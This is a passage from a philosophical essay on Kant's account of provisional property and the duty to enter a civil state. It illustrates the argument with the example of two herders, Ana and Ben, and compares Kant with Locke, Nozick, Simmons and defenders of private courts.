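Kant first asks whether Europeans who have chosen to come near a people with no prospect of civil union may found colonies there by force or fraudulent purchase. Defenders of such colonies argued that large regions would otherwise stay empty. Kant rejects this argument as a pretext that would justify any means to a good end (6:266). He also says that hunters may resist herders or farmers who want to put their land to another use, because each people may decide how to live on its own land. Later he allows settlers to occupy newly discovered land if it is so far from the inhabitants that nobody's use suffers.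 But where shepherds or hunters depend on large open regions, he requires a contract that does not exploit their ignorance about giving up land (6:353). His examples include peoples of southern Africa, Siberia and North America.

Stilz infers that the first possession of these peoples puts duties on Europeans. The inference is strong because a settler can plough an empty valley without touching anybody. If a provisional claim protected only the possessor's person, the settler would not wrong the hunters unless one of them was physically in the way. It would also be odd to require a contract with people who had nothing to give up. The ban on fraud also supports the inference. Innate right does not rule out lies that take nothing from anyone, so cheating the hunters out of their land wrongs them only if the land is in some sense already theirs.

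This does not quite show that Ana has the same claim against Ben. The hunters hold their land as a people, and they may already have common rules that bind them. Their position towards Europeans would then be more like that of a state, whose rights against other states are also provisional. But the Europeans have not agreed to those rules and share no court with the hunters, and Kant still thinks they must respect the hunters' use of the land.

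If Ana may force Ben into a civil constitution, settlers could claim to be doing the same for the hunters. Milioni (2024), in *Nomads, Territory, and the Kantian State*, calls the tension between the duty to leave the state of nature and Kant's ban on forcing nomads into a civil union the "puzzle of the nomads". She looks for the answer in the relation between a state and its territory, and criticizes the suggestion that nomads must settle down to enter a civil state. Kant's wording points to another difference between the cases, since the settlers chose to move near the hunters, whereas Ana and Ben already live near each other.

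Thomason (2016), in *A Kantian Argument for Sovereignty Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, argues that a Kantian theory must include such sovereignty, and not only as redress for past injustice. She notes that other philosophers have expected Kant to reject self-government for indigenous peoples because he does not make political obligation depend on consent. But even if consent is not needed, it does not follow that a stronger party may incorporate a weaker one into its state on terms it alone sets. That would be rule by a unilateral will, which the permission to compel others to enter a state is supposed to end.

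### A right without a duty

Slenzok and Trzcionka argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible. They use the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claims and liberties. One person has a claim against another exactly when the other owes them a duty to do something or to refrain from it. A liberty to do something is only the absence of a duty not to do it. Both teams in a football match are at liberty to score, but neither has a duty to let the other score.

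If Ben has no duty to keep off the field, Ana has at most a liberty to use it, which Ben has too, and she does not own it in any sense. If he does have an enforceable duty to keep off, then on Slenzok and Trzcionka's view her right is already conclusive without a state. Kant cannot simply drop the idea of provisional right, because he thinks that the right to force others into a civil constitution follows from the possibility of owning things. Slenzok and Trzcionka object that only binding property claims could support such a right, since without rights nobody would have a duty to leave the state of nature.

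Ripstein could accept that Ana has no claim to the field, since he already says that nobody in her position has a right, properly speaking. Stilz can resist the other half of the argument, which equates "enforceable" with "conclusive." For Kant, a conclusive right also needs public law to authorize it and settle what it covers. Ben could have a real duty to keep off the field while Ana still lacked a conclusive right, because nobody could authoritatively fix her boundary and his need might override her claim. Slenzok and Trzcionka do not consider this possibility. They count Stilz among the scholars who find no property rights in the state of nature, although they summarize her as affirming present duties. They also quote Kant's statement that nobody is bound to keep off another's possessions but omit its condition about assurance. A conditional duty is still a duty once its condition is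 met, and Hohfeld's scheme can accommodate that.

A different reply, which they attribute to Stone and Hasan, does not depend on Ben having any duty about the field. By demanding that others respect her fence, Ana commits herself to a system in which everyone's claims receive the same respect, and she would contradict herself by refusing to enter one. The duty to leave the state of nature comes from the act of appropriating.

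Slenzok and Trzcionka answer that if there is a duty to leave the state of nature, it exists in the state of nature, and that it must be a duty of right, since Kant allows people to enforce it. An enforceable duty has to correspond to an enforceable right in someone else. If the act of appropriation created that right, they say, it would be a conclusive property right, which Kantians deny anyone can have before there is a state. They conclude that only innate right could support the duty to leave, and argue that innate right favours staying.

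An enforceable right need not be a property right. If Ana's demand gives Ben a right that she submit to a common judge, that is a right against her, and it gives neither of them the field. The reply explains why Ben may hold Ana to public law, but not why she may force him to submit to it, since he has fenced nothing and demanded nothing and so has not committed himself to anything.

Kant permits an owner to force anyone with whom he comes into conflict over whether a thing is his to enter a state with him (6:256). Ben comes into such a conflict with Ana when he keeps grazing his goats after she objects. But Kant derives this permission from the premise that it must be possible to own external things, not from anything Ben has undertaken. If someone doubts that premise, for the reasons that make the step from use to ownership doubtful, Kant has given them no other ground on which Ana could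 force Ben into a state for the sake of her field.

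## Whether unilateralism is a separate problem from assurance and indeterminacy

Even if people must be able to own things, Kant has three objections to Ana's claim to her field before there is a state. The unilateralism problem is that she has tried to give Ben a duty by her own act. The assurance problem is that Ben has no guarantee that she will leave his things alone in return. The indeterminacy problem is that nobody has the authority to settle where her field ends. The best Kantian reply to van der Vossen's conditional duty relied on the vagueness of the rule for acquiring land. That leaves open whether unilateralism is still a problem if Ana and Ben trust each other and agree about the boundary.

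### Assurance

In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein isolates the assurance problem by imagining that people have somehow acquired property and nobody disputes what belongs to whom. Suppose Ben owns an orchard. By claiming it, he tells Ana to keep out. Kant says that anyone who makes such a claim also acknowledges a duty to keep off other people's things, because the obligation comes from a universal rule (6:255). He concludes that Ben need not leave Ana's field alone unless everyone else, including Ana, assures him that they will act on the same principle towards what is his (6:256).

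Ripstein explains the step from reciprocity to assurance through Kant's idea of rightful honour, the duty not to make oneself a mere means for others (6:236). If Ben keeps his goats out of Ana's barley while she remains free to strip his orchard, she can use his trees as she pleases. He is then limiting himself to suit her choices, without a law that limits them both. But Kant also forbids him to wrong her. Ben can fulfil both duties only in a condition that secures each person's belongings against everyone else (6:237), and Kant thinks that only a common will backed by power can do that.

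Hobbes also argued from distrust. When two people agree to exchange goods, one has to deliver first, and he would be foolish to do so unless some power could make the other deliver too. Both can see this, so neither delivers. Hobbes's sovereign solves the problem by changing what people can expect of one another. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein admits that Kant's talk of assurance makes him sound "alarmingly Hobbesian", though he thinks the resemblance is misleading. Ben might correctly calculate that his best policy is to respect Ana's field until she gives him a reason to stop, but Kant holds that she may not force this policy on him. If she has guard dogs and weapons and he has neither, it would be prudent for him to let her take his apples, but that gives her no right to them.

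Kant quotes a Latin maxim that we should presume everyone bad until he has given security to the contrary (6:307). B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka connect it with his doctrine of radical evil in human nature. Ripstein thinks the argument needs no such premise. On his account, Ben may be generous, or may take Ana to be as honest as he is, but he has no duty to assume that she is. The maxim reads more naturally as a remark about people's characters, but this section examines Ripstein's version because it would apply to people of good will.

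It also raises the difficulty that states do not guarantee very much. Nothing will stop most people from walking across a neighbour's lawn tonight. Niko Kolodny used this example against theories like Ripstein's, and *Kantian-Republicanism* (Elijah 2025) reviews the replies. Ripstein replies that the state assures people by providing remedies. A right survives its violation, just as someone who is late for a noon appointment still has to turn up at a quarter past. If Ana takes Ben's apples, a court can make her return them or pay for them, so he has not lost what was his and she has gained nothing. But as Thomas Sinclair objected in 2018, this assumes that the court always finds the thief.

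Sinclair proposed a weaker requirement, under which nobody may be better assured than anyone else. Elijah objects that a state that could not stop a crime wave in its cities would then have to let crime rise in the countryside. He credits Newhouse (2023) with a further proposal, that Ben needs assurance about what Ana owes him rather than about how she will behave. On that view, Ben need not respect Ana's field if she has no duty to respect his orchard, but if they have the same duty, he has all the assurance he can demand.

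None of these versions gives Kant a strong independent argument for the state. If assurance means secure possession, no state fully provides it. If it means equal exposure to theft, Sinclair himself allows that people in an idealized state of nature could have it. And if it means equal obligation, we still have to explain how Ana or Ben acquired the obligation, which is the unilateralism problem. *Nozick and the Natural Duty of Justice* (Christmas 2022) adds that the assurance problem arises wherever people distrust one another, not only under anarchy. Citizens with good reason to distrust their police would seem to face it too.

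Kant's text also ties assurance to unilateralism more closely than Ripstein's division suggests. At 6:256 Kant first says that Ben needs assurance, then that a unilateral will cannot serve as a coercive law for everyone, and then that only a common and powerful will can provide the assurance. The second claim explains why Ana cannot do so herself, even if she is strong enough to keep every thief away from Ben's trees.

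### Indeterminacy

Now suppose Ana and Ben trust each other completely, and her field runs down to a marsh. She fenced three sides and left the fourth open because the marsh kept animals out. In a dry summer the water draws back and leaves a strip of good grass. Ana thinks she took everything down to the water's edge, wherever that might be, but Ben thinks she took only the ground she had sown. They agree on all the facts and on the rule that land goes to whoever first brings it under control, but the rule does not settle whether she controlled the strip.

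They could adopt a second rule about what counts as control, but somebody would have to apply that rule too. Kant argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that rules for applying rules cannot go on forever, so at some point a person has to judge. In the Doctrine of Right he says that original acquisition is the hardest problem of all to solve because how much one can acquire, and of what kind, is indeterminate (6:266).

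Many quarrels are not like this. If Ben merely wants the grass more than Ana does, that gives him no claim to her land. Someone who rejects the ban on murder does not raise a question for a judge either. Ripstein says a state may have to restrain him but need not accommodate his opinion. Slenzok and Trzcionka describe two men who meet in a forest, each claiming to have been the first to control the ground where their parcels overlap. There may be a fact about who came first, and a witness might have settled the matter. A witness could not help Ana and Ben, because they already know everything that happened.

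Ripstein argues that rights need standards that do not depend on either party's opinion. If Ana only had to try her best not to injure Ben, his safety would depend on how capable she was. If a contract meant whatever she took it to mean, his claims under it would depend on her interpretation. Likewise, if Ben gave up the grass just because Ana thinks it is hers, he would be leaving his rights to her judgement, and she would be leaving hers to his if she gave it up just because he thinks it is his. A court can decide for both of them. Its verdict may be mistaken, but it is final because the court has public authority to give it.

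Ripstein goes further, arguing that even agreement would not cure the defect because, from the standpoint of right, it is only a coincidence that the parties agree. This is hard to believe of two neighbours who have never quarrelled, but more convincing when we consider third parties. Ana and Ben may agree that the strip is hers, but a third goatherd who thinks otherwise has no reason to defer to them.

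### Two people who each act in self-defence

The indeterminacy problem can arise without property. Suppose two travellers meet on a path at dusk. One reaches into his coat for a lamp. The other mistakes it for a knife and strikes him, and the first man hits back. Neither has claimed anything or tried to give anyone a new duty. Each has a right to repel an attacker, and each honestly believes that the other is attacking him.

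In actual legal systems, at most one of the two travellers can have acted in self-defence, and the other has at most the excuse of an honest mistake. But Ripstein denies that we can tell them apart just by asking who moved first, since a first blow may be a warranted response to a threat. In a state of nature, each traveller can only go by how things look to him. Kant's precepts then conflict. A traveller must not wrong a man who is merely defending himself, but he need not submit to force just because the other man sincerely thinks it is justified. A court can later find that one of them was wrong. This would not have helped much on the path, but it means that their rights no longer contradict each other.

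Here, too, the parties may know all the facts. Ripstein imagines somebody who shouts at a man at the edge of a cliff and startles him without touching him. The amount of air the shout pushed towards the man does not determine whether it wronged him. So people can face the indeterminacy problem even when no one has acquired anything.

But Ripstein does not think this would be enough to justify a state. If people could not acquire anything, he says, nobody would have the standing to force anyone else into a civil condition. So on his account, at least where only people's bodies are at stake, indeterminacy without acquisition produces honest conflicts but no enforceable duty to set up a court.

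### Removing the defects in turn

Ripstein maintains that each problem would remain if we solved the other two. We can test this by imagining each problem solved in turn.

| Suppose that | Ana and Ben no longer need | They still lack |
|---|---|---|
| everyone is trustworthy | protection from theft | a decision about the grass, and a reason why Ana's fence binds Ben |
| everyone agrees about every boundary | a judge to draw the line | a guarantee that others will keep out, and a reason why Ana's fence binds Ben |
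| an arbiter never makes a mistake | to work out for themselves who is right | a guarantee, a decision where the rules leave the answer open, and a reason why Ana's fence binds Ben |

Ripstein would add that Ben lacks assurance even if Ana is trustworthy, because he is still relying on her good character. That seems too strict. People who live under a good government also rely on the character of its judges and police officers, and if their reliability counts as assurance, it is not obvious why Ana's reliability does not. Ripstein can reply that officials act under a law that everyone has authorized, while Ana acts for herself. But that reply depends on authorization, not on how reliable Ana is.

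If Ana and Ben trusted each other and agreed on the boundary, only the unilateralism problem would remain. Ben knows exactly where the field ends and does not fear for his orchard. He asks why he now has to take his goats the long way round, and Ana says that the field is hers because she fenced it. Neither her honesty nor the clear boundary explains why her fencing it should matter to him.

The unerring arbiter is of limited help. If the rules and the facts determine who owns the grass, the arbiter only tells Ana and Ben what they already owe each other, and this gives them no new duty. If the rules leave the question open, there is no correct answer for the arbiter to give. It can say so, or it can choose a line, but choosing a line means making a rule for two people, and its perfect record on other questions does not entitle it to do that.

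The arbiter also does not remove the complaint about the fence. It could tell Ben whether Kant or van der Vossen is right about his duty, but if Kant is right, knowing this would not make Ana's act binding. In this sense unilateralism is a separate problem, though an opponent can still argue that it has a solution.

### Whether clear rules would be enough

In *Against Kantian Statism*, Christmas (2021) argues that the unilateralism and assurance problems depend on the indeterminacy problem, so solving it would solve all three. He also argues that social conventions can make property rights determinate without a state. If he is right on both points, people have no unconditional duty to set up a state and obey it.

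We can make a strong case that the unilateralism and assurance problems both reduce to indeterminacy. Suppose everyone in the valley understands that a continuous fence and a sown crop make a piece of land the farmer's. Ben then has a standing duty to leave alone whatever anyone acquires in this way, and Ana's fence only determines which land the duty covers today. The unilateralism problem disappears, and so does the assurance problem. Once it is clear that the field is Ana's, keeping Ben out hinders a hindrance to her freedom. The chance that she may rob his orchard does not release him from his duty, just as the chance that she may hit him does not entitle him to hit her. Her force looked arbitrary only because nobody could say whether the field was hers.

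The comparison with hitting is the best part of this case because it raises the question of why duties about property should depend on assurance when duties about bodies do not. Ripstein answers that the right to defend one's body is purely protective, and that two people can both have it without either giving up anything for the other's purposes. Ben's duty to keep off an empty field does require him to give something up, so it must be part of an arrangement that also limits Ana. But a critic can accept this and reply that the convention already limits Ana, because it gives her the same duty towards Ben's orchard whether or not she fulfils it.

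The reduction has more trouble with unilateralism. A convention could be clear to everyone in the valley and still not bind a herder from elsewhere whose people mark their land with piles of stones. On Ripstein's view, it would not bind a valley farmer who no longer accepted it either. Christmas could reply that the duty comes from morality and the convention only makes it specific. We all have a duty not to insult people, for instance, and local custom settles which gestures are insulting. A visitor who learns that a gesture is offensive has to avoid it, although nobody asked him to approve the custom.

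This is a good reply if people have a prior duty to respect whatever others acquire under the local rules. Van der Vossen defends this conditional duty, but Kantians deny that people can apply it to one another without a public authority. Clear rules would remove the unilateralism problem only if people also had this duty. Without it, Ben would know exactly what Ana claimed and still have no reason to respect the claim. So the reduction does not show that indeterminacy was the real difficulty, because it also assumes a disputed account of where Ben's duty comes from.

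In *Property, Authority, and Unavoidable Unilateralism*, Christmas argues that Lockeans must accept that people may acquire property unilaterally where no settled conventions exist. He adds that Kantians must accept unilateral acts too, because somebody has to take the first steps towards an omnilateral authority before there is one. This objection to Kant's solution would have little point if unilateral acts raised no question apart from assurance and indeterminacy.

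### Disagreement and judgement

Jeremy Waldron put disagreement at the center of Kant's argument in *Kant's Legal Positivism* (1996). On his reading, people need positive law, meaning law that somebody has laid down, because they hold different views about justice and will clash if each acts on his own view. Ana's fence would then be a problem mainly because she and Ben disagree about what it achieved. This fits the passage about well-disposed people who each do what seems right and good to them (6:312). It explains less well why Kant says that a unilateral will cannot put everyone under an obligation (6:263), since he does not mention disagreement there.

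Ripstein objects that arguments of this type treat disagreement as a contingent fact about people. He thinks Kant traces disputes to the concept of a right, which lets one person restrain another, but only under a law that is the same for both. If Ana enforces her own view of the boundary, she restrains Ben without such a law, even if he is too timid to object. Waldron's reading, however, has the advantage of explaining why the problem is urgent. If nobody ever disagreed, it would be hard to see what harm came of living without courts.

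One objection to the complaint about private judgement is that when Ana enforces what she takes to be her boundary, she acts on her opinion because she thinks it is correct, as anyone acting on a belief does. She need not think it has special authority because it is hers. Koltonski (2021) defends the Kantian position against this objection by arguing that in a state of nature even good and right-loving people cannot coherently pursue the aim of acting rightly. He uses "unilateralism" for the imposition of one person's judgement on another, which is close to what Ripstein calls indeterminacy. The objection has some force where there is a correct answer for Ana to act on, but none over the strip of grass if the rules leave the matter open. It also does not answer the question about acquisition, because Ben can grant that Ana is sincere and has correctly described what she did without granting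 that her act gave him a duty.

Elijah agrees with Christmas that there is only one problem but thinks it is unilateralism. A judge who decides a case that the law leaves open is settling other people's rights, so he needs the same kind of authorization as Ana. And if assurance is a matter of equal obligation, an authority that can oblige everyone automatically provides it. Elijah also points out that Kant writes far more about the unilateral will than about the other two problems, and he counts only one passing remark about indeterminacy, at 6:266. That count omits 6:312, where Kant uses the example of well-disposed people to show what happens when each relies on his own judgement.

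Elijah is right that all three problems involve one person's choice governing another. Ripstein partly agrees, since he says that each defect reflects the difficulties of unilateral action and gives the legislature priority over the other branches. But having the authority to appoint a judge is different from having appointed one. A legislature might have everyone's authorization to make law and still leave Ana and Ben without a court for twenty years. They would then know whose decision would bind them, but no one would have made a decision about the grass.

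### From 1784 to 1797

Kant seems to have changed his mind about whether people who were just and agreed with one another would still need a civil condition. In his 1784 lectures on natural right, according to notes taken by a student named Feyerabend, he says that nobody has a natural obligation to enter civil society (27:1381). If all human beings had "the same insight into right and the same good will", a civil condition would be unnecessary. Because they do not, everyone may demand that the others leave the state of nature. The supposition removes both disagreement and distrust, so in 1784 Kant apparently thought that nothing else made a civil condition necessary.

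The published book gives the opposite answer. Ripstein finds it in the passage about well-disposed people (6:312), which he takes as Kant's considered view, and he sets the lectures aside. But that passage does not directly contradict the lectures, because its well-disposed people still disagree about what is right. The lectures conflict more sharply with the book's claims that one person's will cannot be a coercive law for others (6:256) and that only an omnilateral will can place everyone under an obligation (6:263). These claims also apply to people who think alike, so Ana's claim would need public authorization even if Ben would have drawn the boundary where she did.

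In the 1784 lecture notes, Kant already describes a public law, a judge who applies it and people giving up the power to force one another (27:1390). By 1797 he seems to have added a reason for these institutions that would still apply if everyone had the same opinions and the same good intentions. This makes it harder to read unilateralism in the Doctrine of Right as another name for disagreement, though it doesn't show that the later argument is better.

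Whether unilateralism is a separate problem affects who may govern. Ripstein pairs each problem with a branch of government: a legislature authorizes people to acquire things, an executive enforces their rights, and courts decide their disputes. If Ana and Ben lacked only security and a clear boundary, they would not need a legislature. Guards who always returned stolen goods and an accurate judge would be enough, whether Ana hired them, a rich stranger sent them, or the judge was a machine. But if Ana's act also raises a problem of its own, so do the acts of the guards and the judge, because they would put Ben under duties on the initiative of someone he had never authorized. Ripstein accordingly says that an executive and a court would merely be exercising their officials' unilateral choice if no legislature had authorized, in everyone's name, the laws they applied.

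## Why private enforcement does not become public authority

For a Lockean, Ana's guards and judge need only her authorization, because she already has a right to enforce her claim to the field and can let other people exercise it for her. A government could then be the same kind of agency with many more customers, and it would have only the powers they had before hiring it. If so, we could explain its authority without supposing that it acts for everyone.

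### Locke's executive power

In the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke describes people without a government as free and equal but subject to a law of nature, which forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions (§6). He argues that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and that if one person may enforce it, everyone may, since nobody has a superior (§7). Anyone may therefore punish a thief, even one who stole from someone else, as far as punishment serves to repair the wrong and deter others (§8). Only the victim also has a right to compensation (§10).

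Locke expects readers to find this doctrine strange, and he defends it with the example of foreigners (§9). An English court will punish a visitor who commits murder in England, although on Locke's view English legislators have no authority over him. Locke infers that the court must be using a power that every person naturally has over every other. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a court can punish only people who have consented to its laws, but Kant does not think so. A Kantian could reply that public law covers everyone in its territory because their rights against one another depend on it.

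Locke thinks people have good reason to leave this condition because it lacks a settled and known law, an impartial judge and enough power to carry out a just sentence (§§124–126). These defects closely resemble Kant's three problems, but Locke thinks any rational creature who studies the law of nature can understand it, and that people misapply it because they are ignorant or favour themselves. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein accordingly calls Locke's problem empirical: people are good, but not quite good enough to manage without an arbiter. On Locke's view, Ana's right is already complete, and only its protection is unreliable.

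Staying in the state of nature may be foolish, but Varden (2026) points out in *Nozick's Kantian Roots* that people do not wrong anyone merely by being imprudent. Locke therefore denies that anyone may subject another person to political power without that person's consent (§95). Those who consent give up their private power to punish, make the community the umpire between them (§87) and authorize its legislature to make laws for them (§89). They form a single body in which the majority decides (§96). This makes Locke's commonwealth more than a security firm, but it can punish only because its members have given it their own power to punish. Anyone who refuses stays in the state of nature, and Locke says that the others do him no injury by uniting without him.

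### Nozick's state without a contract

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, starts from Locke's state of nature in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and tries to derive a state without a contract among all its members. He claims that the state's rights are "decomposable without residue" into the rights of individuals. Every step in his argument must therefore rely on something that individuals already have a right to do alone.

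In Nozick's story, friends agree to answer one another's calls for help. This keeps everyone on call, and a quarrelsome member can summon the rest on any pretext, so some people start to sell protection. Like Locke, Nozick assumes that Ana may enforce her rights herself and can transfer this power to others. He also assumes that her contract with a protective association binds both sides before any state exists.

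Associations will sometimes support opposite sides in a dispute. If one usually wins the fights, the loser's customers have a reason to switch to the winner. If each is stronger near its own headquarters, people will move closer to their own association or switch to the one that is strong where they live. If the associations are evenly matched, they may tire of fighting and agree to accept the decisions of a common court. Nozick expects that in each case nearly everyone in an area will end up under one system, which he calls the dominant protective association. Nobody needs to plan this, and he does not claim that an association gains any new right by becoming dominant.

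A few people, whom Nozick calls independents, still enforce their own rights. He argues that a person may resist anyone who tries to punish him by a procedure that, after conscientious thought, he finds unreliable or unfair. Clients transfer this right to the association too, so it may forbid independents to use procedures it considers too risky against its clients. This step assumes that Ana, acting alone, could stop Ben from enforcing a claim against her because she distrusts the way he reached it. Nozick accepts that independents have the same right. The association differs only in having the strength to make its own view prevail, so he says it has a monopoly in fact and not by right.

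An association that enforces this ban only for its paying clients is what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state. He argues that it must do more by comparing independents with a driver who has epilepsy. We may forbid him to drive even though he might never have hurt anyone, but we must compensate him for the disadvantage. The association must likewise compensate independents for stopping them from enforcing their own rights against its clients. The cheapest way is to protect them in disputes with its clients, who cover whatever part of the cost the independents cannot pay. The association then becomes a minimal state, which protects everyone in the territory to some extent. On Nozick's account, its clients are paying for what they have taken from independents, although they appear to be giving money to the poor.

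Compensation is hard to reconcile with the idea that rights are inviolable. Varden says that neither Lockeans nor Kantians have been much persuaded by it, because people do not have inviolable rights if others may override them in return for compensation. One might also object that if Ben has no right to use a risky procedure, nobody owes him anything for stopping him, and if he has such a right, nobody may stop him. Nozick thinks this overlooks a third possibility, that people might have a right to forbid an action only if they compensate whoever may no longer do it. That is coherent, but it lets each individual in the state of nature restrict others on terms he did not negotiate with them, a power Locke gave nobody over an innocent person.

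### Why pooling powers does not create a title

On Ripstein's reading of Kant, Ana has no right to force Ben off the empty field, because he may rightfully resist her until there is a public authority. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein adds that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it.

Now suppose that Ana and ninety-nine neighbours form an association. Its guards can enforce her claims for her, but she cannot give them a right that she lacks. They will probably win, since they have more people and better weapons, but if Ben was entitled to resist Ana, he is entitled to resist them too. The members' agreement does not change this, because it cannot bind outsiders (6:263). Their joint will is still a private will in relation to Ben.

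The association also has trouble enforcing its own contracts. If someone attacks Ana and her guards stay at home, she can hardly compel them to come during the attack. She could not enforce a claim to compensation afterwards either, because her rights under the contract are as provisional as her right to the field. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* concludes that no agreement for mutual protection is enforceable without a public authority. If that is right, Nozick's story fails at the first contract, before any association becomes dominant.

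The objection is narrower for attacks on people's bodies, since Ana may repel an attacker without anyone's authorization. A bystander who helps her is also hindering a hindrance to freedom, so it seems that a group of bodyguards could pool genuine rights to coerce. But those rights would not entitle them to collect damages from the attacker the next day or keep people off an empty field, and protective associations mostly sell services like these.

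A Lockean will reject the premise that Ben may rightfully resist. If the field is Ana's, he wrongs her a second time by resisting, even if he sincerely believes he is in the right. So the objection to pooling cannot refute Locke on its own. Kantians must first show that Ana's claim does not yet bind Ben, using the arguments about unilateral acquisition, assurance and indeterminacy. If those arguments fail, Ana has title to the field and the guards she hires may enforce it.

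The objection has more force against Nozick because he accepts part of its premise. He lets people resist a claim, even one that may well be correct, if they conscientiously distrust the procedure behind it. Ben may therefore resist the association on the same ground that the association has for resisting him. Nozick cannot say that one must give way because the other is right about the facts, since he makes the right to resist depend partly on what each has reason to believe.

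### An independent refuses the verdict

Suppose Ben finds two of his goats dead and sees blood on Ana's dogs. He questions three herders who were nearby, decides that the dogs killed the goats, and takes two of Ana's sheep as compensation. Her association tells him to return the sheep and bring his complaint to its court, which will hear it for free. He refuses because Ana pays the judges and he does not, so its guards come and take the sheep back.

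On Locke's view, whether the guards wrong Ben depends on whether Ana's dogs killed his goats. If so, Ben had a right to compensation, and the guards helped Ana keep what she owed him. Nozick would let the association intervene before anyone has settled this question, if it considers Ben's way of judging too risky and gives him a hearing. For a Kantian, neither side has an enforceable claim to the sheep. The court might well have reached a more accurate verdict than Ben, but it has no more authority over him than he has over Ana.

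Varden argues that the association's greater accuracy does not justify its intervention. She imagines an independent called Jo Locke, who knows more than anyone else about rights and procedures and is also the most virtuous person. To keep its monopoly, the minimal state has to force Jo to use procedures worse than Jo's own. In Varden's view, this subjects Jo to the will of a stronger private person, which is what libertarians say they oppose.

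Nozick could limit the ban to procedures that really are unreliable, but then, if Jo's procedure is reliable, Jo may continue to enforce claims against the protective association's clients, and the association has no monopoly. He could instead let the association ban every procedure that it has not approved. But anyone else may also refuse to approve other people's procedures, so Jo's procedure would be forbidden only because the association is stronger. Either the association has no right to exclude Jo, or its right does not come entirely from individuals who could exclude others in the same way.

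Varden then supposes that Jo is a Black trans woman who has suffered a sexual assault, knows who did it and expects the minimal state to discriminate against her. She may have no evidence that would convince a third party, but she would face that difficulty in a public court too. Libertarians, however, commonly defend private discrimination as part of freedom of association. If the state is a private association, Varden argues, its owners are free to discriminate against Jo and still make her use its court. A public court claims to judge her on the principle that it acts for her as well as for everyone else, and it would violate that principle if it treated her this way.

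In 2011, Massimo Renzo offered another way to justify including honest independents. As Christmas explains in *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, Renzo bases the state's legitimacy on self-defence and argues that even an honest person who refuses to join puts her neighbours at risk, because they cannot know in advance what procedure she will follow if either accuses the other. This also explains why an association would treat a rival association's clients differently from independents, since it can learn the rival's rules and expect the rival to hold its clients to them.

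Christmas argues that people can wrong others by exposing them to a risk that makes it unreasonable to do what they have a right to do. He imagines someone who aims a missile at a neighbour's house and keeps lightly tapping the launch button. The neighbour could stay at home, but it would be foolish to. In a society without a state, Christmas thinks, uncertainty could become so widespread that everyone had reason to treat everyone else as a threat, even people who were doing nothing in particular. Their rights would then protect them very little, and an organization that could credibly monopolize force might be permitted to do so.

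Jo is not tapping a launch button, however, and people could reduce their uncertainty by asking her to publish her procedures. If she did so and had always kept to them, the case for conscripting her would be weak. Christmas thinks that uncertainty is likely in a stateless society, not that it is part of the concept of one. His argument can therefore justify a monopoly where people have reason to fear each other, but relying on it means giving up Kant's claim that even well-disposed people need a public authority (6:312).

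### Actual consent

The American philosopher A. John Simmons keeps Locke's requirement of consent. According to Ripstein, Simmons distinguishes justifying a state, which means defending the morality of its claims, from showing that it is legitimate, which means showing that it has the authority to enforce them. On this distinction, Nozick might show that a minimal state would be good and could arise without injustice, but this would not authorize an actual state to govern people who had never agreed to join it. Similarly, a restaurant's good food does not entitle it to bill people who have never eaten there.

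Simmons would let Ana's association do to Ben whatever Ana could do alone, such as recovering stolen goods. It could not tax him, make laws for him or require him to use its courts unless he agreed. Simmons does not accept that Ben agrees merely by living in the valley. Staying would count as consent only if he understood that he was making a choice and could reasonably refuse. Since few people have consented in this way to the states that govern them, Simmons concludes that existing states are not legitimate, although we may still have good moral reasons to obey many of their laws.

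This position is more consistent than Nozick's, but its defenders must accept that an ordinary court has no special authority over most of the people who appear before it. When Ben and the association disagree about the sheep, one of them may be right, but neither has to accept the other's judgement. Simmons can accept this because he thinks natural rights already bind them both. Kantians avoid this conclusion by rejecting consent as the source of political authority, but they must then explain how an institution can act in Ben's name when he has refused to let it.

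Kantians also argue that consent would not be enough to create a public authority. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein treats consent as a contractual right, which cannot be conclusive before there is public law. An agreement to create a government would then presuppose the authority it was supposed to create. Simmons would reply that people can bind themselves by promises whether or not a court exists, which is hard to deny when two people have made a promise to each other. The Kantian argument is more convincing for children and newcomers, whom a contract signed today could not bind.

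### Enforcement by competing courts

Other defenders of private enforcement question whether a state is any less unilateral than an association. Slenzok and Trzcionka take up Christmas's argument that conventions can settle questions of property without a state, and extend it to law and the courts. They argue that a legislature can change what everybody owes at any time, whereas a private judge has authority only over people who choose him. Other judges may adopt his ruling if they find it useful, so the law can develop gradually without anyone having a monopoly on making it. They cite common law, which judges built up through their decisions, as evidence that such an order is possible.

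Slenzok and Trzcionka also use one of Kant's remarks against him. In an essay of 1793 he says that every member of a state may coerce every other, except its head, whom nobody may coerce (8:291). If freedom requires that we can bind others only as they can bind us, a sovereign whom nobody can coerce seems a bigger exception than Ana's fence. Kant would answer that the sovereign acts for everyone. They reply that the people who make the laws are still a small group of individuals, and that appealing to the general will does not explain how their decisions become everyone's.

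This is a serious challenge to Kant, but it weakens his case for the state more than it supports private courts. English common-law judges were royal officials, and the Crown's officers enforced their judgements. Their example shows that law can develop case by case, but not that courts can manage without a public authority. A competing court would also have to deal with a person who rejects its conventions. Slenzok and Trzcionka say that a dissenting latecomer may be at fault for refusing to follow a working convention, and they compare him with someone who insists on driving on the left where everyone else drives on the right.

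The comparison is persuasive about roads because everybody needs some rule and it hardly matters which one. The convention about fences matters a great deal to Ben because he may lose his pasture under it. More importantly, once a court enforces the convention against him, the court's authority over him no longer comes from his having chosen it. Slenzok and Trzcionka could let him stay outside the arrangement, but then they would need some other way to settle his disputes with people inside it. Or they could bind him without his consent, but then private courts would lose the feature that was supposed to make them less unilateral than a legislature. They admit that some unilateralism remains but argue that a state involves more of it. They also admit that their case fails if such conventions cannot arise or survive without a state, which they regard as a question for political economy.

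### A perfect agency with everyone as a customer

Suppose that one agency has signed up everybody in the valley, including Ben. It never punishes an innocent person, protects the poor as well as the rich, and charges no more than it costs to run. Lockeans should find nothing missing, because the agency enforces people's rights correctly and has the actual consent that Simmons requires.

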